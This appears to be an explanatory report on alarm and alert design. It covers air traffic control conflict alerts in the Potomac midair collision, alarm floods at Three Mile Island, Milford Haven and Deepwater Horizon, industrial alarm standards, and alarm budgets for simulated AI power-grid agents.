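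| 20 | He asks the Army crew whether they have the jet in sight; at about the same time, the jet's TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | He tells the Army crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them presses a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks the key words |
| 15 | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
| 7 | The conflict alert stops |
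| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot to move left, guessing that this is why the controller asked |
| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter and pull up |
| 0 | The conflict alert starts again as the aircraft collide |

When a controller recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close, FAA rules call for a safety alert. The controller says "traffic alert", gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, advises a turn or a change of height, ending with "immediately". The controller gave neither crew this alert. He did not tell the helicopter crew where the jet was or how far away, and his one instruction, to pass behind it, did not get through. He told the jet's crew nothing about the helicopter, then or earlier, although he had meant to get back to them. They could only hear him question the helicopter crew, with the conflict alert sounding in the background.

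The controller told investigators that after the alert he saw that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it was supposed to be, so he had understood the problem. The NTSB attributes his asking a question instead of issuing a safety alert to workload. Ninety seconds before the collision he had seven airplanes and five helicopters on his frequencies, and asking a question takes less thought than composing a safety alert. In slides presented at its board meeting, the NTSB (2026) adds that visual separation had worked many times before, which made it harder to notice when it was failing.

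Twenty-six seconds was also very little time. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) cites averages of about 11 seconds for a controller and pilot to exchange messages about a manoeuvre, and 10 to 12 seconds for an aircraft set up for landing to level off and start climbing. Adding the 6 seconds the controller took to respond gives 27 to 29 seconds, so nobody could count on the jet to be climbing in time.

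The jet could have avoided the helicopter by levelling off, without climbing. It was at 341 feet six seconds before the collision, and the helicopter was at about 278 feet when they collided. If the jet had levelled off at 341 feet, it would have passed roughly 60 feet above the helicopter. If the controller had given an instruction instead of asking the question, the jet might just have levelled off in time. The question, the blocked instruction and the instructor's reply took up 5 of the 20 seconds that remained.

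### One alert for three kinds of conflict

Three algorithms check for conflicts independently. One detects straight paths that will bring two aircraft together, one detects conflicts that involve a manoeuvre, and one detects aircraft that are already close. Any of them can trigger the same alert, which consists of a tone, a flashing "CA" beside each aircraft, and an entry in a list at the top of the screen. The system draws the controller's attention to a pair of aircraft and leaves the rest to the controller, so the display doesn't show which algorithm found the conflict or how soon the aircraft might meet.

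An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could give each conflict alert algorithm its own colour or sound, so the lack of distinct signals is a design choice rather than a technical limit. Distinct signals would help controllers see why an alert had started, but they would be a poor guide to severity, because two aircraft close together can be moving apart while two much farther apart can be heading straight for each other.

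The alert also stopped for most of the last seven seconds, possibly because the jet was just finishing its turn towards the runway, and a turn changes an aircraft's projected path. Anyone who took the silence to mean that the conflict was over would have been wrong.

Controllers at the airport told investigators that they heard conflict alerts "often". The alert tone is audible in 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the 30 minutes before the collision. Some of these tones came from the same alert, since radar replays show five separate activations in the final 18 minutes. Controllers said that the alert often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the problem. The tower supervisor did not recall hearing the last alert.

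Most of these alerts were probably nuisance alarms rather than false ones, because airplanes and helicopters did fly close together there. Between October 2021 and December 2024, they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. Usually a helicopter pilot had agreed to keep clear by eye, so the controller didn't need to act.

The NTSB treats the same close passes as evidence that the FAA should have used to foresee a collision. An FAA program that automatically flags risky operations produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Counting alerts can therefore be worthwhile even when they are useless to a controller at the time, as long as someone investigates why there are so many.

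### What controllers do with conflict alerts

The FAA commissioned the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts. The researchers matched automation records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts. Of these, 231 came from en route centres, which handle traffic between airports, and 376 from terminal facilities, which handle traffic near them.

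Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route alerts and 44% of the terminal alerts, or 51% overall. Of the aircraft that did receive a response, 67% received it before the alert began. About a third of the alerts ended within 12 seconds en route or 15 seconds in terminal airspace, before any response to them could have taken effect.

From these figures, the researchers estimated that as many as 87% of en route alerts and 81% of terminal alerts gave controllers no information they needed. Simple addition produces the same estimates. In terminal airspace, for example, 44% of alerts got no response, and 67% of the remaining 56% is about 37%, for a total of 81%.

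Both figures are upper limits ("as many as"), although the NTSB quotes them as a plain range. The calculation counts every alert without a response as a nuisance, including any that led a controller to check two aircraft and correctly decide not to intervene. The 70% rule for unreliable aids doesn't apply to the share of warnings that are useful, but Allendoerfer and colleagues compared their result with it and doubted that the alerts significantly helped controllers.

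Many of the aircraft in these nuisance alerts were military flights, training flights or helicopters whose routes the controller had already agreed. The system has no access to those agreements, so better sensors would not remove most of the alerts. Elsewhere, sensors are the main problem. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace to be false. One cause was a misalignment in how the system combined position data from different sensors, which engineers can correct.

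In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no clear cry-wolf effect in 495 real alerts from en route centres, about 45% of which they classed as false. Based on laboratory experiments, one would expect a strong effect with so many useless alerts. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but the extra non-responses were not to true alerts, and controllers there were no slower to respond.

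The two studies are compatible because the 81% to 87% includes alerts about real conflicts that the controller had already handled, while the 45% covers only alerts where no real conflict existed. Ignoring a useless alert does no harm unless it leads controllers to ignore true ones too. Controllers are well protected against this because they watch the traffic themselves and can check an alert at a glance. In the laboratory, people who could check alarms also ignored fewer of them, unless they were too busy.

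A tower controller who is working two jobs may well be too busy. The reassuring result also may not apply to the Washington tower because it depended on pilots avoiding each other by eye, whereas en route controllers keep aircraft miles apart by radar. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample that Allendoerfer and colleagues checked led even to an operational error, the FAA's term for losing the required separation, so the field data don't include the kind of event that matters most. Zero in 1,573 is still statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 500.

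The Potomac controller took six seconds to respond to the conflict alert, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another pilot. That was well below the median delay among alerts where the controller's first action came after the alert, which was 78 seconds for an advisory and 88 seconds for an ordinary control instruction.

If nuisance alerts affected the Potomac controller, they more likely affected what he said than whether or how quickly he responded. Of the aircraft that got any response in the 2007 study, over 90% got information about the other traffic, but only about a third got an instruction to change course, height or speed. Controllers followed up by asking pilots to confirm that they could see the other aircraft often enough that the researchers gave these checks their own category. The Potomac controller's question was a normal response to a conflict alert, but nearly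 all conflict alerts are less serious than that one was. An experiment that measured only response rates and delays would have counted his response as a success.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The NTSB calls desensitisation "a concern" in its slides but doesn't mention it in its statement of probable cause. The statement does include the missing safety alerts, which the board attributes to the tower's workload and the lack of a process for assessing risk as traffic built up.

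### Warnings in the two cockpits

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It gave a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. It could not then instruct the pilots to climb, because the jet was at about 450 feet and TCAS withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Designers set that limit to spare pilots many unneeded instructions near airports, including during visual separation, and accepted that TCAS would sometimes fail to give a needed instruction at low altitude.

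The airline, PSA, trained its crews to follow a resolution advisory promptly, but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The alert, "Traffic, traffic", did not indicate where to look. To find out, the pilots would have had to study a cockpit display while hand-flying a turning approach at night. They did not discuss the advisory, and they saw the helicopter about a second before impact.

The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its pilots carried tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but crews seldom watched the tablets when flying low along the river. The tablets' sound did not feed into their helmets, and the helicopter's noise would have drowned it out.

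Many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position using ADS-B Out, and aircraft with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts. An NTSB simulation showed that with ADS-B In and suitable software, the jet's pilots would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision. A second alert, 35 seconds before the collision, would have placed the traffic at two miles.

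These warnings would have given the crew almost 40 more seconds and shown them where to look. The crew would still have had to find a helicopter against city lights, or abandon the landing without seeing it. The NTSB cites a model in which pilots closing on another aircraft at 120 knots in daylight reach an 85% chance of seeing it only 12 seconds before a collision. The Potomac aircraft were closing at about 200 knots in the dark. Such systems also work best when every aircraft broadcasts its position, which the helicopter was not doing because its transponder settings were incorrect.

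An instruction to manoeuvre would have been more useful. ACAS X has the same altitude limit on these instructions as TCAS, so the standard version would only have given a traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier. In simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90% when ACAS X could give instructions down to 300 feet. With a helicopter version still in development, the risk fell by more than half without changing the limit.

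The 90% reduction depends on crews following the instruction. In the European radar data, pilots properly followed only about a third of instructions to climb or descend. Lowering the limit would also produce more nuisance advisories, and aircraft within 10 nautical miles of the airport were already receiving about 15 resolution advisories a month. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and require them only if they prove safe.

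### Grading the alert by severity

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make tower alerts more noticeable and meaningful "based on the severity of the conflict triggering the alert" (A-26-20) and provide training once the new alerts are in place (A-26-21). According to AVweb's *Changes Needed In Systems And Training*, the board had previously asked the FAA to redesign conflict alerts so that they reliably captured controllers' attention and produced fewer false alarms.

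Allendoerfer and colleagues had already sketched a graded alert in 2007, using the time left before the aircraft lose separation as the measure of urgency:

| Level | Time left | Display | Sound | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Long | "CA" flashes slowly in red | None | Monitor; tell the pilots about the traffic if possible |
| Alert | Short | Whole label turns red and flashes slowly | Slow, low tone | Tell the pilots; an instruction is advisable |
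| Alarm | Almost none | Whole label turns red and flashes fast | Fast, high tone | Give an instruction at once |

Most alerts would then be silent, and the loudest sound would be rare enough for controllers to take it seriously. But it is hard to define a loss of separation when pilots are keeping clear by eye, because the FAA sets no minimum distance for that. An alarm that used the ordinary radar minimum would sound throughout the day for helicopters whose pilots had agreed to keep clear visually.

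Washington's records suggest a workable limit. From January 2018 to February 2025, helicopters on the two main river routes came within 1,000 feet of an airplane about 66 times a month, and within 500 feet about 6 times a month. An alarm set at 1,000 feet would have sounded about twice a day, and one set at 500 feet about once every five days. The true numbers would be higher because the system would have to act on predictions, and some would be wrong. But even several alarms a week would be far fewer than five alerts in 18 minutes.

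The NTSB expects graded alerts to reduce controllers' mental load and speed up their reactions to the most critical conflicts. The laboratory evidence for graded alarms is limited, and at the Potomac a faster reaction could have saved a few seconds at most. The larger benefit would come from the last column of the table, because a controller who knows that the top alarm always requires an instruction doesn't have to decide whether to question the pilots or instruct them. Pilots since Überlingen similarly don't have to decide between following TCAS and following the controller.

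The alert could also suggest what the controller should say. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), an FAA-funded guide, cites a system for runway conflicts that already calls out "Go around!" to controllers.

Grading makes nuisance alerts quieter but does not remove them. A shorter look-ahead time could prevent some of them. FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation with controllers that tested cutting this time from 40 seconds to 35 or 30, with findings due in the first half of 2024. A preliminary field study in 2018 had suggested that the change could reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. But if a controller and an airliner need 27 to 29 seconds to respond, a 30-second look-ahead leaves only 1 to 3 seconds to spare.

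Better prediction avoids that trade-off. Tang (2014) tested a proposed replacement for the conflict alert in simulations that used real traffic. A setting that alerted only for severe conflicts eliminated nuisance alerts caused by aircraft on visual approaches. The normal setting more than halved alerts about aircraft the controller was not controlling. The Potomac jet was flying a visual approach, so anyone considering the severe-only setting should first check that it would have alerted before that collision.

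The system used in the Washington tower also lets controllers stop the tone and the flashing for a pair of aircraft, but restarts both if the pair breaks the standard separation. The *Signal Design Handbook* suggests that controllers should also be able to tell the system when pilots have agreed to visual separation. It recommends that the sound normally return if a conflict persists, but not for these aircraft.

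That exception looks unwise after the Potomac collision. The controller had approved visual separation nearly two minutes earlier, so if he had used such a function, the alert might never have sounded. The snooze function that Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed is safer, because a silenced alert would return once the conflict became urgent enough, for example 45 seconds before a projected loss of separation, whether or not the pilots had seen the right aircraft.

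### The FAA's response so far

In September 2026, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). AVweb's *NTSB* lists the proposal to require ADS-B In among the disputed recommendations but does not mention the conflict alert.

The ALERT Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set up a task force to identify improvements to the conflict alert. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, the bill would also require an evaluation of the altitude limits on cockpit warnings, including whether overlapping alerts could distract pilots and controllers. The House passed the bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, after the Senate had passed a different one, as Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports.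 Lawmakers were still negotiating nearly two years after the collision, according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

The FAA has moved faster to restrict the traffic itself. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts, and it later issued a notice prohibiting visual separation. Its administrator, Bedford, defended the notice to lawmakers in May 2026. AIN (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency's analysis had found "a structural reliance on visual separation" in places where it was not enough to control the risk.

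These changes should improve the conflict alert too, even if its software stays the same. Many of the tower's nuisance alerts probably came from helicopters passing close to airliners by agreement. If those passes stop, controllers will hear fewer alerts, and a larger share of them will need a response.

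## Alarm floods in process plants and nuclear control rooms

The Potomac controller had a single alert to interpret, but an operator at a refinery or a nuclear plant can receive a hundred within minutes, because one failure disturbs the equipment connected to it. When a pump stops, the flow downstream drops, the tank that feeds it fills, and each change triggers its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. By a common definition, it begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

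Nearly every alarm in a flood may be true, so the positive predictive value can be close to 100%. The operator still learns little, because most of the alarms indicate effects of the failure, such as high pressure or low flow, rather than the failure itself. The threshold rule in the first section applies to each warning separately, but in a flood the cost C of one more alarm includes the delay it adds to all the others, so C grows with the queue.

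### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve then failed to close, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed mechanical, human and institutional failures for turning a minor fault into severe damage to the reactor core.

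The commission found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The plant had no alarm for the stuck valve, so sorting the alarms would not have produced a warning about it. A light on the panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that it was shut.

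Other instruments could have shown the operators their mistake. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, including those for the tank that collected the escaping coolant. The pipe leading from the valve was hot, but the operators were used to high readings because a valve there had been leaking before the accident. Several instruments went off their scales. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the list.

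Meanwhile, a safety system with control authority had automatically started high-pressure pumps, which injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the system, so when they saw the water level rising in one vessel, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Designers often keep a human in charge to catch the machine's errors, but in this case the operators cancelled a correct response because their instruments misled them.

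The operators at Three Mile Island had been badly prepared for the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators there also interfered with the injection pumps. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. Nobody passed the correct response on to the plants.

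The control room was also in poor order on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the commission that at least 52 alarms had always been lit, and a maintenance tag hung over one of the valve indicator lights. A new alarm is much harder to notice among 52 lit ones than on a dark panel. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. One operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility changed nothing.

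### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators spent about five hours trying to keep the cracking unit running, but they should have shut it down, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

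A control valve was closed while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a distillation column but couldn't get out, so the column vented into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The liquid collected in the knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid before it reaches the flare. When the drum overfilled, liquid surged into its outlet pipe, which was weakened by corrosion and broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

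In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had divided the alarms between them and needed only 15 seconds to read and judge each one, they would have got through 88, fewer than a third, with no time for anything else. They missed the alarm they most needed, which was for high liquid level in the knock-out drum.

About 87% of the alarms in the control system had high priority, so priority did not make the critical alarm stand out. The display graphics also gave no overview of the process. An overview might have led the operators to ask why so much liquid was going in and so little coming out, but they worked on the symptoms instead.

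The refinery had changed its pumping arrangements without properly assessing the consequences. Emptying the drum at a high rate was no longer automatic and required manual action. The change took control authority away from a machine and left an alarm in its place. The *Milford Haven incident summary* from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, recommends critical high-level alarms that promptly start removing the liquid, a limit on the total number of alarms, and a documented response for each alarm.

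### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas and oil from the well it was working on burst onto its decks and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died.

The rig had a general alarm to tell everyone of an emergency, and the crew had to sound it by hand. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes the sequence. A gas detector would trigger a sound and a light at three control stations. Someone there would acknowledge the alarm and send a person to investigate. The procedure required the crew to sound the general alarm, as a separate step, once two or more detectors had gone off.

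Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, said the crew had also "inhibited" some of the detectors. He testified that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) adds that the system had been in this state for a year.

Others disputed what this meant. Transocean, which owned the rig, cited an inspection that month which had found no detectors inhibited except those being serviced, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. *Critical Alarms*, on the shipping news site gCaptain, argued that inhibiting an alarm stopped only the automatic steps after it, which were unnecessary with a staffed bridge, and that the people on watch would still have heard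 the alarm. The Coast Guard followed Williams's account, describing inhibited detectors as reporting gas to the panel without sounding an alarm.

Enough detectors were working that night to send several gas alarms to the bridge. The officer on watch acknowledged them but did not sound the general alarm until after the explosions. Asked why, she said, "It was a lot to take in." She was also answering telephone calls while a colleague searched the video screens for the source. He later phoned the workers in one of the areas with gas alarms, but nobody answered.

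An automatic general alarm might not have saved those who died, since the first explosion followed the first alarms almost at once. It would still have been the better design, because sounding a horn is one of the least harmful actions a machine can take and requires no diagnosis. Too many false alarms at night would have been a good reason to repair the detectors, or to require two of them to trigger before the horn sounded.

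Shutting down the engines was a harder decision. Detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes could warn of gas but could not stop the engines or close the vents. The officer on watch could have done both, but she had no training in doing so and no procedure for deciding when. When the engine control room phoned to ask what was happening, she did not mention the gas. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. A shutdown would also have cut the power that held the rig in position over the well, and drifting could have damaged its connection to the well. Because there were good arguments for either choice, the company should have settled on one in advance instead of leaving it to an officer with a few seconds to decide.

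The crew had left other protections off for much longer. One system was meant to cut power to an important control panel if the panel lost the air pressure that kept gas out. It sometimes caused needless shutdowns, so they had bypassed it. A crew member told the chief electrician that it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet did the same. In September 2009, auditors found the fire and gas panel beside the drill floor showing several active faults and an override, and the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about them.

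### What the alarm standards require

Three documents now guide the design of industrial alarm systems. EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users, draws on the lessons of Milford Haven. In 2009, before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the American standard ISA-18.2 turned similar ideas into requirements, and IEC 62682 made them international in 2014.

All three start from the strict definition that an alarm must tell the operator about an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal may go on a display or in a log, but it should not be an alarm. This rule removes many of the nuisance alarms for which the benefit B is zero.

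Calling a specialist is an acceptable response to an alarm, provided that the specialist can arrive and act in time to prevent the damage. Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* that control room operators at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, deal with alarms first and consult specialists about faults beyond their own abilities.

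To apply the definition, a team of operators and engineers goes through the alarms one by one, a process called rationalisation. For each alarm, they write down the likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the action the operator should take and the time available. They remove any alarm for which nobody can name an action.

The team then sets each alarm's priority from two of those entries, the severity of the consequence and the time available. The guides recommend that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At Milford Haven, 87% were high priority, so the label carried almost no information.

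The remaining targets concern the number of alarms that reach each operator. The main ones in ISA-18.2, which IEC 62682 largely shares, are approximate:

| Measure, for one operator | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes (150 a day); at most about 2 (300 a day) |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the 10 most frequent | Under 1% to 5% |
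| Alarms that switch rapidly on and off | None |
| Alarms that stay on for more than a day | Fewer than 5 |
| Alarms suppressed without authorisation | None |

EEMUA 191 also rates the number of alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset. Up to 10 should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably make the operator give up on the alarm system. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had shared their alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

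Describing a system takes several of these measures. Suppose an operator receives 100 alarms in a day, 90 of them in a single ten-minute period. The daily total is well within the target. The one bad period is 0.7% of the day's 144 ten-minute periods, which is also within the target. The flood exceeds only the limit of 10 alarms in any ten minutes.

### Writing up one alarm

Suppose, using invented numbers, that liquid starts to escape from the knock-out drum when the drum holds 36 cubic metres. In the worst upset the engineers consider credible, liquid enters at 2 cubic metres a minute while a small pump removes 0.5, so the volume rises by 1.5 a minute. A larger pump can remove 2.5 a minute, but someone has to go to the drum and start it.

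The team estimates that the operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 3 to confirm it and 5 to have a colleague start the pump, which takes another minute to have an effect. The total is 10 minutes, and the team allows 15 for safety. The drum gains 22.5 cubic metres in 15 minutes, so the alarm has to sound when the drum holds 13.5.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Knock-out drum level high, at 13.5 cubic metres |
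| Likely cause | A process unit is sending liquid to the flare |
| Consequence of no response | Liquid enters the flare pipe, which may break and release flammable gas |
| Action | Start the large pump; find the unit that is venting and stop its feed |
| Time allowed | 15 minutes |
| Priority | High |
| Silencing | No shelving; removal from service only with a substitute measurement |

Writing this down exposes problems that an alarm limit alone would hide. If the drum often holds 15 cubic metres in normal operation, an alarm at 13.5 will sound every day, and operators will learn to ignore it. Raising the limit to 20 would stop the daily alarms, but the drum could then overflow in less than 11 minutes, leaving almost no margin. The plant would need a bigger drum or a faster response.

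The estimate of one minute to notice the alarm is also too optimistic. A knock-out drum fills up during plant upsets, when the operator is likely to be facing a flood of alarms. At Milford Haven the operators did not notice the alarm. A team that took account of this would probably conclude that the large pump should start automatically, since needless pumping does little harm and the operator could still stop it. Working out how much time the operator has to respond can therefore show that a warning-only system is the wrong choice for a particular hazard.

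### Ways of silencing an alarm

Operators will always need to silence some alarms. A broken sensor can keep an alarm sounding all night, and a unit shut down for maintenance will trigger low-flow alarms throughout. The standards permit operators to silence alarms in four ways and require a different record for each.

| Method | Effect | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | Stops the sound and the flashing; the alarm stays on the list until the condition clears | The time, and preferably who did it |
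| Shelving | Hides one alarm for a limited time, after which it returns | Who shelved it, why and until when, on a list that every shift can see |
| Suppression by design | Hides an alarm automatically in plant states where it means nothing | The reason, the logic and its test results, plus a log of each use |
| Removal from service | Turns an alarm off until someone restores it, usually for repair | The reason, who approved it, what protection replaces it, and a check before its return |

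Acknowledging an alarm is the mildest response, but the record of it can still mislead. It shows that someone pressed a button, and during an alarm flood people press it to stop the noise. The officer on Deepwater Horizon acknowledged the gas alarms, so a log of acknowledgements would have made it look as if the officer was responding to them.

Shelving silences an alarm only temporarily, so that it isn't forgotten. An operator who silences an alarm for a good reason may have gone home by the time the reason no longer applies. If the alarm returns after a few hours, the next shift has to decide about it again. The five-year bypass on Deepwater Horizon had no time limit, and nobody had to justify it a second time. The paper tag at Three Mile Island was a kind of record, but it hung over the indicator. A list of silenced alarms is useful only if the incoming shift reads it, so many plants make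 it part of the handover.

A time limit on shelving doesn't help if operators renew it by habit. An alarm shelved every night for a month needs a repair or a new alarm limit, and the easiest way to find it is to check the shelving log.

Suppression by design is the only one of the four that can reduce a flood as it happens, since an operator receiving an alarm every few seconds has no time to shelve them. If a compressor stops, for example, the system can show that one alarm and hide the thirty low-flow and low-pressure alarms that always follow. But one of the thirty could have a separate cause, which the operator might then miss. The logic also depends on correct information about the state of the plant. At Milford Haven the control system showed a closed valve as open, and at Three Mile Island the panel showed an open valve as closed. Logic that relied on either signal could have hidden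 the alarms that contradicted it. Language models that sort or explain alarms would start from the same bad data.

### Whether fewer alarms mean better responses

Companies that clean up their alarm systems usually report a fall in the number of alarms. Large falls are often easy to achieve, because a few faulty or badly set alarms cause much of the total. If an operator receives 600 alarms a day, and 400 of them come from ten alarms that keep switching on and off, repairing those ten cuts the total by two-thirds, to 200, which is below the upper limit of 300.

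This is worth doing, and operators will welcome it, but it may do little to reduce the next flood, in which hundreds of different alarms go off once each. Reducing those alarms takes rationalisation and suppression by design, which are slower. A plant can therefore report a large drop in alarms on ordinary days and still be as exposed to a flood during an accident as it was before.

The deeper objection is that a count of alarms doesn't measure what operators do. The targets rest mainly on experience and engineering judgement about how many alarms a person can handle. They are sensible as limits, since nobody could have coped with the rate at Milford Haven. It is less clear that fewer alarms produce better responses below those limits. Wickens, Rice and colleagues found that controllers did not respond more slowly at air traffic centres with more false alerts, but plant operators rely more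 than controllers do on alarms to know where to look.

Alarm counts are also easy to lower in harmful ways. Raising an alarm's limit makes it sound less often but leaves operators less time to respond when it does. Disabling an alarm removes it from the count, so the inhibited detectors on Deepwater Horizon would have improved the rig's alarm rate. Because suppression can lower the count this way, the standards set a separate target of zero for unauthorised suppression, which works only if people record what they suppress.

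A better test would measure operators' responses directly. Many plants already train operators on simulators, so a company could replay the same upset with the old and new alarm systems, using different crews, and record how long each crew took to find the cause and whether it took the right action. A test based on Milford Haven would measure how many crews started emptying the drum before it overflowed. Such a trial would cost much more than counting alarms and would need enough crews to separate the effect of the alarms from differences in skill, but it seems worth doing for the few alarms with the worst consequences.

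## AI advisers in power grid, nuclear and air traffic control rooms

Plants usually meet the alarm standards by starting with too many alarms and removing some. The designer of an AI adviser can limit the number from the start by penalising the adviser for each alarm. The organisers of a 2021 competition on running power grids tried this in simulation. The language models that researchers have built to advise nuclear operators are also still demonstrations. The Dutch grid operator TenneT and the FAA each have an AI adviser in operational use, but these help staff plan hours or days ahead and do not warn of immediate danger.

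### A grid agent that pays for its alarms

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition, which drew 100 participants. Each entry was an agent, a program that ran a simulated grid for up to a week in five-minute steps. The grid had 36 substations, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent could disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change how much power each plant produced. An opponent program cut a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which could overload its neighbours. The run ended as soon as any demand went unmet.

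The agent therefore controlled the simulated grid, and its alarms warned of its own failures. An alarm meant that a blackout looked likely and an operator should take over. The agent also had to specify which of three areas the trouble would come from.

The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget, α, with a maximum of 3. At each step t,

α(t + 1) = α(t) − 1 if the agent raised an alarm,

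α(t + 1) = α(t) + 1.5/288 if it did not.

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovered by 1.5 a day. The agent could raise an alarm only if the budget was at least 1. With a full budget, it could raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before raising another.

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, which would give an operator time to study the problem. An alarm in the last 10 minutes was too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too early. An agent that got through the week without a blackout scored 100, and one that had a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. For a valid alarm m minutes ahead, the reported scores fit the rule

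100 × (1 − ((m − 35)/25)²),

with a third taken off if the agent named the wrong area. (The paper gives the rule without the square.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead thus earned 64 points for the right area and about 43 for the wrong one. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

Needless alarms carried no direct penalty, and an agent that avoided a blackout scored 100 however many it had raised. But they could leave the agent with no budget when it needed to warn. In the threshold rule, C is the harm of a false alarm, and here it grows as the budget runs down. An agent with a full budget can risk warning on a weak suspicion, but if an agent with a budget of exactly 1 does so, it will be unable to warn again for the next 16 hours.

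The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Most of the failed alarms came only 10 minutes before the blackout, often because the opponent had just cut a high-voltage line. The runner-up raised one alarm 75 minutes before a blackout and then ran out of budget. Some of the well-timed alarms were partly luck, because the agents had run out of budget and would probably have warned again closer to the blackout if they could.

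The agents were much worse at locating the trouble. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the correct area, while random guessing would have got about three right. An operator who trusted the alarm would usually have started looking in the wrong part of the grid.

Most alarms were also not followed by a blackout. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, or roughly 83 alarms. If one alarm was valid before each of the five blackouts it predicted, about 6% of its alarms were true. The runner-up's figure is about 4%. Some of the other alarms may have flagged real trouble that the agent then fixed, but an operator who responded would have found nothing to do. In the chemical plant experiments, people came to ignore most alarms when the alarms were only slightly more reliable than these. But a grid operator who gets fewer than one alarm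 a day can more easily check them all.

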